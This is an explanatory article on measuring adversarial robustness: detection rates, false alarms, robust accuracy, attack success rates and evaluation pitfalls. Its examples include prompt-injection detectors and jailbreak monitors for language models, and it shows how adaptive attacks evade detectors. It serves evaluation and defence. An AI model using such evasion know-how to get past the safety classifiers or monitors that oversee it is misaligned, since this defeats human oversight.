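# Measuring adversarial robustness: detection accuracy, false positive rate and performance under attack

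## What is measured: attacks, alarms and the four possible outcomes

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps working correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the problem to work from 1988 and to 2004 papers on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to alter inputs so that neural networks fail. The problem now affects malware scanners, face recognition and the filters that screen messages between users and chatbots.

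Testing for robustness means measuring performance twice, first on ordinary inputs and then on inputs that an attacker has altered. In either measurement, a system that raises alarms can miss something hostile or flag something harmless. A single percentage cannot show all of these results separately, so each needs its own term.

### Attacks and threat models

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit sign", or "favourable" and "unfavourable" for a film review. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one case that NIST describes, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a classifier to misclassify the signs even though a driver could still have read them.

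Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so attacks on text often replace whole words while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) covers attacks on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier changes its answer after the swap, although a person would still judge the review the same way.

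A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between.

For images, the limit on changes is usually a number called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, call a perturbation η ε-bounded if ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value changes by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary digital image, ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, judged changes of 8/255 and 16/255 imperceptible, and changes of 32/255 visible. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead cap the overall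 length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm), so a budget of 2 in their tests is not comparable with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. Software has different constraints, since altered malware is useless if it no longer runs.

An attacker may want any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or a false alarm. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) altered texts so that a detector flagged them while the classifier still labelled them correctly. False alarms therefore need to be counted under attack too.

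### Three set-ups

The simplest thing to test is a classifier on its own, which raises no alarms and only gives right or wrong answers. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing library, describes the routine for images. The tester records the share of images the classifier gets right (its clean accuracy), runs the attack, then records the share again. The second share, measured over all the test images, is the robust accuracy.

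A detector instead flags hostile inputs, such as malware, altered images or prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or tool description so that a language model will follow them. It usually gives each input a score, which should be higher for hostile inputs, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses as its score the number of attack-related features that an image activates inside a model that handles both images and text. It sets the threshold using unaltered images alone, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 2%, score above it. The prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) have a default threshold of 0.5. Lowering a threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent inputs.

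Malware and injected instructions are hostile even when their makers have made no attempt to evade a detector. Attacking the detector means also disguising them so that it misses them. A test that uses only undisguised samples, however many, therefore measures how well the detector catches ordinary malicious inputs but not how well it performs under attack.

A detector can also screen inputs for a classifier, which then labels only those that get through. This adds rejection as a possible answer, which is right for a hostile input and wrong for a benign one, whatever label the classifier would have given. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), adding a detector raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under an attack designed against the defence. The paper calls both figures robust accuracy, but only the second counts rejection of a hostile input as a success.

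### The four outcomes

"Positive" here means "flagged as hostile". *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word this way for poisoned tool descriptions, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does so for web pages that carry injections. An input is either hostile or not, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes.

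| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile input** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| **Benign input** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

The usual rates are fractions of these counts:

- True positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or the detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TPR
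- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TPR and FNR are calculated from hostile inputs only, and FPR from benign inputs only. A test set with no attacks therefore has no TPR, and one with only attacks has no FPR. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes both kinds of set and marks the missing rate as undefined. Precision and accuracy combine the two rows of the table, so they change with the proportion of hostile inputs in the test even when the detector stays the same.

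A detector can do well on attacks and badly on benign inputs, or the reverse. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared several detectors on 659 test records. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a small model built for this task, caught 90.0% of the malicious records but also flagged 69.0% of the benign ones, including documentation and how-to text. A small language model with no training for the task classified the large majority of inputs as safe and caught only 11.6% of the attacks.

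The formulas also don't specify what counts as hostile. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of prompts built to get around a language model's safety training, a monitor with an FPR of 1% caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but 81.5% of all attempts. Both are legitimate detection rates, the first for someone who wants to prevent harm and the second for someone who wants early warning of attackers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early paper on detecting altered images, normally counts only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, and puts the failed ones in a separate group so that an alarm on one of them does not count as a false alarm.

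A language model acting as the detector sometimes returns something unreadable or declines to answer, and these responses fit none of the four outcomes. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* counts unreadable responses as errors, whereas *BrowseSafe++* generally excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from the calculation. A detector that often fails to give a usable answer will look better under the second rule.

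### What papers mean by "detection accuracy"

Gao and colleagues use "detection accuracy" to mean TPR. Their method scored 97.94% against one standard attack on images, so it missed about 2% of the adversarial examples. They state the false alarm setting, 1%, separately. Kaul and colleagues report a "binary detection accuracy" of 97.8% against another standard attack, but they mean overall accuracy, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms as errors. On a test set split evenly between clean and attacked images, a detector could score 97.8% by catching every attack and flagging 4.4% of the clean images, or by raising no false alarms and missing 4.4% of the attacks. Readers need the TPR to tell these cases apart, and Kaul and colleagues list it as a separate measure.

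In research on object detection, "detection accuracy" means how well a model finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them, not how well it flags attacks. Lébé and colleagues score their detector by mAP@50, a mean average precision in which a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). One of the attacks they test makes objects vanish from the output. The score then drops because the model misses those objects. No part of the system is designed to flag the attack.

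Another variant of detection accuracy applies to adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places on an object. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured "patch detection accuracy" as how closely the area a defence marks as a patch matches the patch's true area. NAPGuard located patches best, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

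Other labels need the same translation, and the quickest way to interpret an unfamiliar one is to look for its denominator. Gao and colleagues' "false rejection rate" is the FPR. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports "accuracy on benign prompts", which is 1 − FPR, so its scores of 0.98 and 0.88 for two safeguards mean that one wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts and the other 12%. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports a "malicious accuracy" of 97.10% and a "benign accuracy" of 26.82% for Meta's PromptGuard, which correspond to a TPR of about 97% and an FPR of about 73%. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) report "clean accuracy" for a detector of altered network traffic, which is also 1 − FPR. "Attack success rate" ordinarily refers to attacks that achieved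 their goal, but *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* uses it for the share of attacks that the detector failed to flag.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 inputs reach a detector and 100 of them are hostile. The detector flags 90 of the hostile inputs and 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. An attacker then learns to disguise hostile inputs, and the detector catches only 30 of the 100, while its false alarms stay the same. The last row of the table describes a detector that never flags anything.

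| | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 | 90% | 2% | 31% | 97.9% |
| After the attack | 30 | 70 | 198 | 9,702 | 30% | 2% | 13% | 97.3% |
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 99.0% |

The useless detector has the highest accuracy. The attack multiplied the misses by seven but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 of a percentage point. The original accuracy of 97.9% also does not show that more than two thirds of the original alarms were false.

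The reason shows up when accuracy is written in terms of the two rates. If h is the share of inputs that are hostile (the base rate), then

accuracy = h × TPR + (1 − h) × (1 − FPR).

When 1% of inputs are attacks (h = 1%), TPR has a weight of 0.01 in accuracy, so a 60-point fall in TPR lowers accuracy by 0.6 points.

Real test results show the same pattern. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tested two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier for language models, on 724 adversarial and 16,573 benign prompts. The first version had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.77, and the second had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.81. These figures imply accuracies of about 98.3% and 98.0%. The second version missed more than twice as many attacks, roughly 240 against 110, but its accuracy was only slightly lower. A classifier that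 never flagged a prompt would have had an accuracy of 95.8% on the same data.

Balancing the test set makes the misses visible, but it understates the share of alarms that will be false when attacks are rare. Sharma and colleagues tested a baseline detector on 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked inputs. It missed 3,351 of the attacked inputs and flagged 265 of the clean ones, for an accuracy of 81.9% and a precision of 96%. With the same TPR and FPR in traffic that is 1% hostile, accuracy rises to 97.0% but precision falls to about 20%, so four in five alarms are false. Accuracy alone can thus hide either missed attacks or false alarms, depending on the mix of inputs. *Feature Squeezing* had already rejected accuracy as a guide in 2017 because real inputs are mostly benign, and set its detector's threshold to flag no more than 5% of legitimate images.

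## Accuracy before and after an attack

If the denominators are consistent, any two of a classifier's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) can be used to calculate the third. These metrics can still rank two models in opposite orders, so readers need to know which one is relevant to their decision.

### Three formulas

For a test set of N unaltered inputs whose correct labels the tester knows,

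clean accuracy = (inputs labelled correctly) / N.

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. It counts an input only if the model labels it correctly under every change that the perturbation budget ε allows, including no change at all:

robust accuracy = (inputs labelled correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less) / N.

Nobody can try every allowed change, even on a small image. The tester instead runs an attack, which is a program that searches for a change that makes the model fail, and counts the inputs for which it finds none. ASR describes the same search from the attacker's side:

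ASR = (correctly labelled inputs that the attack turns into errors) / (inputs labelled correctly before the attack).

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define ASR this way so that the attack gets no credit for mistakes the model was already making. They attack only the images that the model gets right, and the rest count as failures without any attack. Suppose the model labels C inputs correctly and the attack breaks K of them. Then clean accuracy is C/N, ASR is K/C, and the C − K survivors give a robust accuracy of (C − K)/N. Since C − K = C × (1 − K/C),

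robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

In *RobustBench*, the documentation of a public benchmark that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run two attacks in turn on 50 images. The model labels 46 of the images correctly before the attacks, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The first attack makes it mislabel 19 of those 46, and the second makes it mislabel 1 of the remaining 27, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 20/46, or 43.5%. The model still labels the other 26 correctly, which gives a robust accuracy of 52%. This equals the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly labeled images that neither attack changed (92% × 56.5%).

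The formula doesn't hold if ASR is calculated with a different denominator. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all inputs. With that denominator, ASR equals 1 − robust accuracy if images the model already gets wrong count as successes, and the same 50 images give an ASR of 48%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) divides by the inputs the model classifies correctly when the attacker wants any error, but by all inputs when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

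The formula can also fail if the tester attacks every image and counts the correct labels afterwards. An attack may accidentally change the model's wrong answer to the right one, and that image then counts as robust even though the model misclassifies the original.

### When ASR and robust accuracy disagree

Suppose a tester runs the same attack against two models on the same 1,000 images.

| | Correct before | Lost to the attack | Correct after | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
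|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 950 | 380 | 570 | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| **Model B** | 800 | 240 | 560 | 80% | 30% | 56% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy than model B, even though the attack success rate against it is also higher. A loses more correct answers to the attack, but it starts with 150 more than B and still has 10 more afterward.

Robust accuracy is the right measure for choosing a model to use under attack, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the attacker caused it or the model would have made the mistake anyway. Attack success rate (ASR) is suited to studying the attack itself, or to finding out how often an attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Clean accuracy measures performance when there is no attack.

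Most systems face a mixture. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, and these are otherwise like the rest, then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

With 10% of inputs under attack, model A is right on 91.2% of all inputs and model B on 77.6%. A is more accurate both before and after an attack, so its overall accuracy is higher at every value of q. A buyer who looked only at ASR would have picked B, the less accurate model.

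ASR means little on its own. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an ASR of 0% because no attack can change its answer, yet it gets only 10% of a balanced ten-class test right.

Such reversals also occur among real models. RobustBench ranks models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The model in eleventh place has a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so its ASR is 27.8%. The model in twelfth place has 88.74% and 66.10%, for an ASR of 25.5%, so ranking by ASR would swap the two.

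### Detectors that catch different malware

For a malware detector, the usual ASR is the share of detected malware that escapes detection once the attacker has disguised it. This makes models harder to compare, because each one detects a different set of files before the attack. If one detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and another catches only the 300 most blatant, the attack on the weaker detector has to disguise only blatant files. Those are difficult to disguise, so the weaker detector may well show the lower ASR.

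Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) met this problem in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, which compares nine versions of a detector retrained every month to keep up with new malware. They set each version's alarm threshold to give the same FPR on the same benign files, then attacked only the malware files that all nine versions detected at those thresholds, so all nine ASRs had the same denominator. They repeated this for five months of malware and for FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

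The detector turns each program into an image and then classifies the image. The study tested it against two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly makes small changes to the image's pixels to increase the model's error, whether or not a working program could produce such an image. MalGuise edits the program itself, rerouting its function calls and inserting instructions that do nothing, so that the malware still runs. The table gives averages for five of the nine versions.

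| Version of the detector | MalGuise ASR | PGD ASR (budget 8/255) | Detection rate without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.9% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Trained on MalGuise attacks, new malware only | 5.1% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Trained on MalGuise attacks, old and new malware | 3.2% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Trained on PGD attacks, budget 2/255 | 13.8% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| Trained on PGD attacks, budget 8/255 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 57.5% |

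The version with the lowest MalGuise ASR misses more than two thirds of undisguised malware. Li and colleagues instead recommend the version with an ASR of 5.1%, because it detects almost as much undisguised malware as the undefended detector. Neither kind of training reliably helped against the other attack, so an ASR also needs to be reported with the name of the attack.

The common set contains only files that every detector catches, so adding one poor detector removes files for all the others and can change their ASRs. The set ranged from 54 files, in one month at the strictest setting, to 541 in the largest case. Multiplying the last column by (1 − ASR) does not give the detection rate under attack, because the two figures come from different sets of files, and those in the common set are probably the hardest to disguise.

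To measure that rate, a tester can attack every malware file that a detector catches, then divide the number still detected by the total number of malware files in the test. This detection rate under attack is the detector's counterpart of robust accuracy, and its denominator is the same for every model. The common set has the narrower purpose of comparing how well different detectors keep detecting the same files under attack.

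Overall accuracy mixes missed attacks with false alarms, so it is a poor substitute for measuring each separately. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) found that the accuracy of earlier detectors of machine-written text fell close to chance when an attacker rewrote the text to sound more human. On a balanced test set, a detector could get that score by guessing or by labelling every text as human-written.

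### Accuracy at one budget and across many

Each robust accuracy figure applies to one attack budget, ε. A plot of robust accuracy against ε starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε increases.

Testing each budget separately would be slow, so Dong and colleagues search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, trying larger and smaller budgets until they have a close estimate. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that budget. Images the model already gets wrong have a smallest perturbation of zero.

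The median of these smallest perturbations is a common one-number summary. It is the budget at which half the test images are misclassified, where the curve crosses 50%. A larger median means the attacker typically has to change an image more.

Two defences that Dong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, RSE and Convex, show that measuring accuracy at only one point can be misleading. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Convex trains the network so that its robustness at a perturbation budget of 2/255 can be proved mathematically. The attack was the basic iterative method, which builds up a perturbation in many small steps.

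| | RSE | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (budget 0) | 86.1% | 66.3% |
| Median smallest successful perturbation | 0.018 (about 4.6/255) | 0.016 (about 4.1/255) |
| Accuracy at a budget of 8/255 | 23.5% | 34.3% |

RSE is ahead of Convex without an attack and at the median. By 8/255 it is almost 11 points behind, so the two curves must cross somewhere in between. An evaluator would recommend RSE based on the medians alone but Convex based on the accuracy at 8/255 alone.

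Results at a single attack budget can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the malware study, the model trained on PGD attacks at 2/255 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.2% at that budget, but 75.9% at 8/255. The training made it robust to changes of about the size it was trained on, but gave little protection against larger ones.

Some researchers prefer a point further along the curve, or an average over it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the distortion needed to break 90% of the images, which depends on images that are harder to break as well as typical ones. They also found that the required distortion per pixel generally fell as image resolution rose, so these distances can be compared fairly between models only at the same image size. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) add up the model's remaining confidence in the correct label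 across all budgets up to a limit. Their measure can distinguish between weak defences whose robust accuracies are all close to zero.

Cinà and colleagues point out that the area under an accuracy curve depends on where the curve starts, so high clean accuracy raises a model's score regardless of how well the model resists attacks. The area, like any average over budgets, also gives weight to budgets that may not matter to the system's owner. Showing the curve itself avoids both problems. If there is no room for it, the clean accuracy, the accuracy at the threat model's budget and the accuracy at a larger budget convey most of its shape.

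### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is called empirical robust accuracy. If an attack changes an image so that the model misclassifies it, the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that test set.

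Accuracy measured under an attack can be far higher than the true robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested ADP, a defence that combines several networks, at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.0% under a single-step attack, 12.2% under the many-step attack from the comparison above, and 2.4% under an attack that sees only the model's output scores. Its true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 2.4%.

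Weak attacks can also rank models in the wrong order. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. Accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack for each of eleven models. Under PGD, a WideResNet scored 48.4% and a transformer scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the transformer scored higher, with 43.1% to the WideResNet's 42.4%. That gap is only seven images and would be weak evidence by itself, but Croce and colleagues also list the transformer above the WideResNet.

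Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model gives the correct label under every allowed perturbation, so it is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. One common method calculates, layer by layer, the range that each internal value must stay within under any allowed perturbation. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

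The calculated ranges are usually wider than the values the network can really reach, so the proof fails on some images that are in fact safe. This is why certified accuracy is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

One certified model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an empirical robust accuracy of 32.64% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The difference is only 40 of the 10,000 test images, on which the tested attacks failed but robustness is unproven. The model's clean accuracy, however, is 44.73%, about half that of the leading models.

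A better attack may lower a model's empirical robust accuracy, but it cannot invalidate a correct proof of robustness. The proof covers only the size and type of perturbation it was written for, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to a slightly larger perturbation or a sticker on a road sign. This certified model is preferable to one with an empirical robust accuracy above 70% only if the attacks used to measure that accuracy might have missed many inputs that fool the model.

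### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model and also accepts results from outside attacks, including attacks designed against a particular defence. It ranks models by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure from any of these evaluations. The table shows the leaders as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and May 2026 for ImageNet, along with a model not trained against attacks. The ImageNet rows come from the benchmark's downloadable collection, which omits a few models on the full leaderboard.

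| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| | MixedNUTS (sixth place) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
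| | Swin-L from a 2023 comparison of training methods | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| | MixedNUTS (fourth place) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when an attack makes changes that people can hardly see. Ordinary models misclassify nearly all of them, despite high accuracy on clean images. The top ten CIFAR-10 entries all date from 2023 or 2024, so the list may be missing newer work that nobody has submitted.

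The ranking uses each model's best known figure, which can be lower than its AutoAttack result. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%. Another model on the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way, and an older one from 18.50% to 7.40%. Higher figures published elsewhere may come from a different attack, so it is worth checking which one was used. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, lists the MeanSparse model for ImageNet at 62.12%, an AutoAttack result more than three points above the model's best known figure.

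Comparison with the ordinary models in the table also understates how much clean accuracy robust models lose. On ImageNet the leader has a higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a different, more capable kind of network. When *VanillaBench* paired robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 to 20 points less accurate on clean images. The two halves of the table are also not comparable, because ImageNet has many more classes and the attacker there gets only half the budget.

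MixedNUTS shows why clean and robust accuracy should be reported together. It gives up some robust accuracy for better clean accuracy, and the formula for mixed traffic gives the share of altered images above which that trade lowers overall accuracy. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS classifies more images correctly than the leading robust model unless an attacker alters more than about 71% of them. On CIFAR-10, it loses more robust accuracy for a smaller gain in clean accuracy, and the threshold falls to about 27%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. An owner who considers errors chosen by an attacker worse than accidental ones should favour the robust model at a lower share of altered images.

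### When the boxes stay and the accuracy goes

An object detector has no single right or wrong answer for each image. Testers sometimes use the number of boxes it draws as a quick sign of damage, because attacks usually make boxes disappear. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports a case where this sign fails.

One study ran the same PGD attack on four detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. At a budget of 8/255, one of them, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes, but most of those were wrong. Its mean average precision, the accuracy score described earlier, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. YOLOv3-tiny, an ordinary detector of similar clean accuracy, lost 99.6% of its boxes under the same attack, a drop that any monitor counting boxes would have detected.

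The number of boxes didn't fall steadily as the perturbation budget grew. EMS-YOLO lost 75% of its boxes and 59% of its accuracy score at a budget of 2/255, but 29% of its boxes and 92% of its score at 8/255. The box count alone would wrongly suggest that the detector was more accurate under the larger perturbation.

A stronger attack, with 100 steps instead of 10, removed 89% of the boxes but left the accuracy score at 0.056, slightly higher than the weaker attack did. Both attacks work by lowering the detector's total confidence, so the stronger one removed more boxes without reducing accuracy further. A tester should therefore use the lowest accuracy that any attack produces, even if it comes from a nominally weaker attack.

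Only one of the four spiking detectors and none of the ordinary detectors in the study behaved this way, so the result is a counterexample, not a general pattern. Kang and Baek check for it by subtracting the percentage drop in the number of boxes from the percentage drop in the accuracy score. The difference was 63 points for EMS-YOLO and about −4 for YOLOv3-tiny. A tester who has already measured accuracy needs only the box counts before and after the attack to make the same check.

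## Choosing attacks strong enough to test the claim

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper bound, so weak attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier whose developers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It labelled 89.48% of images correctly under one attack and none under two others with the same perturbation budget.

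Trying changes at random is no substitute for a good attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. An attacker would search for the fault deliberately, but a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

### What the evaluator has to fix and report

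The threat model comes before the choice of attacks, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without one. It also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, someone who fools the model with a different kind of change has learned something useful but has not disproved the claim.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Adding one fixed random vector to a network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

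*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, measures an attack's effort by counting its forward and backward passes through the model. A forward pass gives the model's answer, and a backward pass gives the gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. Every attack gets 2,000 passes per image. Counting steps would be less fair, since some attacks need several passes per step and others restart or tune their own settings as they run.

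| What to report | Examples |
|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong label; one chosen label; a missed detection; a false alarm |
| Knowledge | everything, including the detector's parameters; the design only; answers to queries only |
| Allowed changes | up to 8/255 per pixel; any edit that leaves the malware working |
| Queries | 2,000 passes per image; 10 trial runs against the live defence |
| Compute | hardware and running time, with the steps, restarts and settings of each attack |
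| Attempts | one final try per input; success if any of 100 tries works |

An evaluation needs to report queries and attempts separately, because an attacker may query a private copy of a model thousands of times and then submit a single input to the real one.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

By 2017, several research groups had given up on making classifiers label adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. The detectors seemed to work well against simple attacks. One that monitored the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial images, and the first stage of another had reportedly caught 80% with no false alarms.

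Carlini and Wagner tested three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and tries only to fool the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker builds a similar detector, attacks that, and hopes that the same images will fool the original.
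- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters too, and searches for images that fool the classifier and the detector together.

Even at the first level, a stronger attack was enough for Carlini and Wagner to show that six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their developers believed. The best version of the inner-layer detector they could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and flagged 28% of the clean ones. The first stage of the other detector caught 62% of the adversarial images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an FPR of 37%. Since that detector rejected an image if any stage flagged it, the whole chain flagged 92% of clean digits.

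Attackers with perfect knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector had caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits made by the zero-knowledge attacker. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker, who did not know the detector's parameters, still succeeded 98% of the time.

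The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly while switching off random parts of it, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images produced by the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a badly scaled objective in their own attack. They rewrote the objective to look for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and the success rate rose to 98%. An evaluator who stopped after the first tailored attack would have reported that the defence worked reasonably well. The detector still forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, although people could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

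Two years later, the guidelines called resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen more defences with attacks designed for each, and again found that the original evaluations had overstated robustness.

### Signs that the attack failed

Robust accuracy can be high because the defence works or because the attack failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues set out checks for telling which is the case in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). They repeated flawed evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then fixed the attacks and measured robust accuracy again. The table shows six of the seven, plus a model whose evaluation was sound.

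| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Robust accuracy with the original attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradients vanished | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | gradients too erratic to follow | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | stopped too early, with very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
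| JPEG compression of inputs | ignored the compression step | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | stopped too early or got stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |
| Ordinary training against attacks | none found | 48% | no repair needed |

The ensemble and the model trained against attacks both started at 48%, so a reader could not have told from that number that one of them had no robustness.

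**Vanishing gradients.** Most of these attacks follow the gradient, so they have no direction to move in if it is zero. Defensive distillation makes a network so confident that rounding turns its gradients into zeros. Croce and Hein found the same fault in a CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and appeared to be 79.67% under an attack that relied on the vanished gradients. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing its predicted labels, and made a similar attack far more effective. The model's accuracy under all four attacks was 40.22%.

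If the model's error is still rising when the attack ends, the attack needed more steps. When Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 100, the ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0%. A result that no longer changes with more steps is harder to interpret, because the attack may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levels off at a poor result after a few steps, while a version that reduces its step size when progress stalls does better. If extra steps don't help, the tester should change the step size, the objective or the whole attack before crediting the defence.

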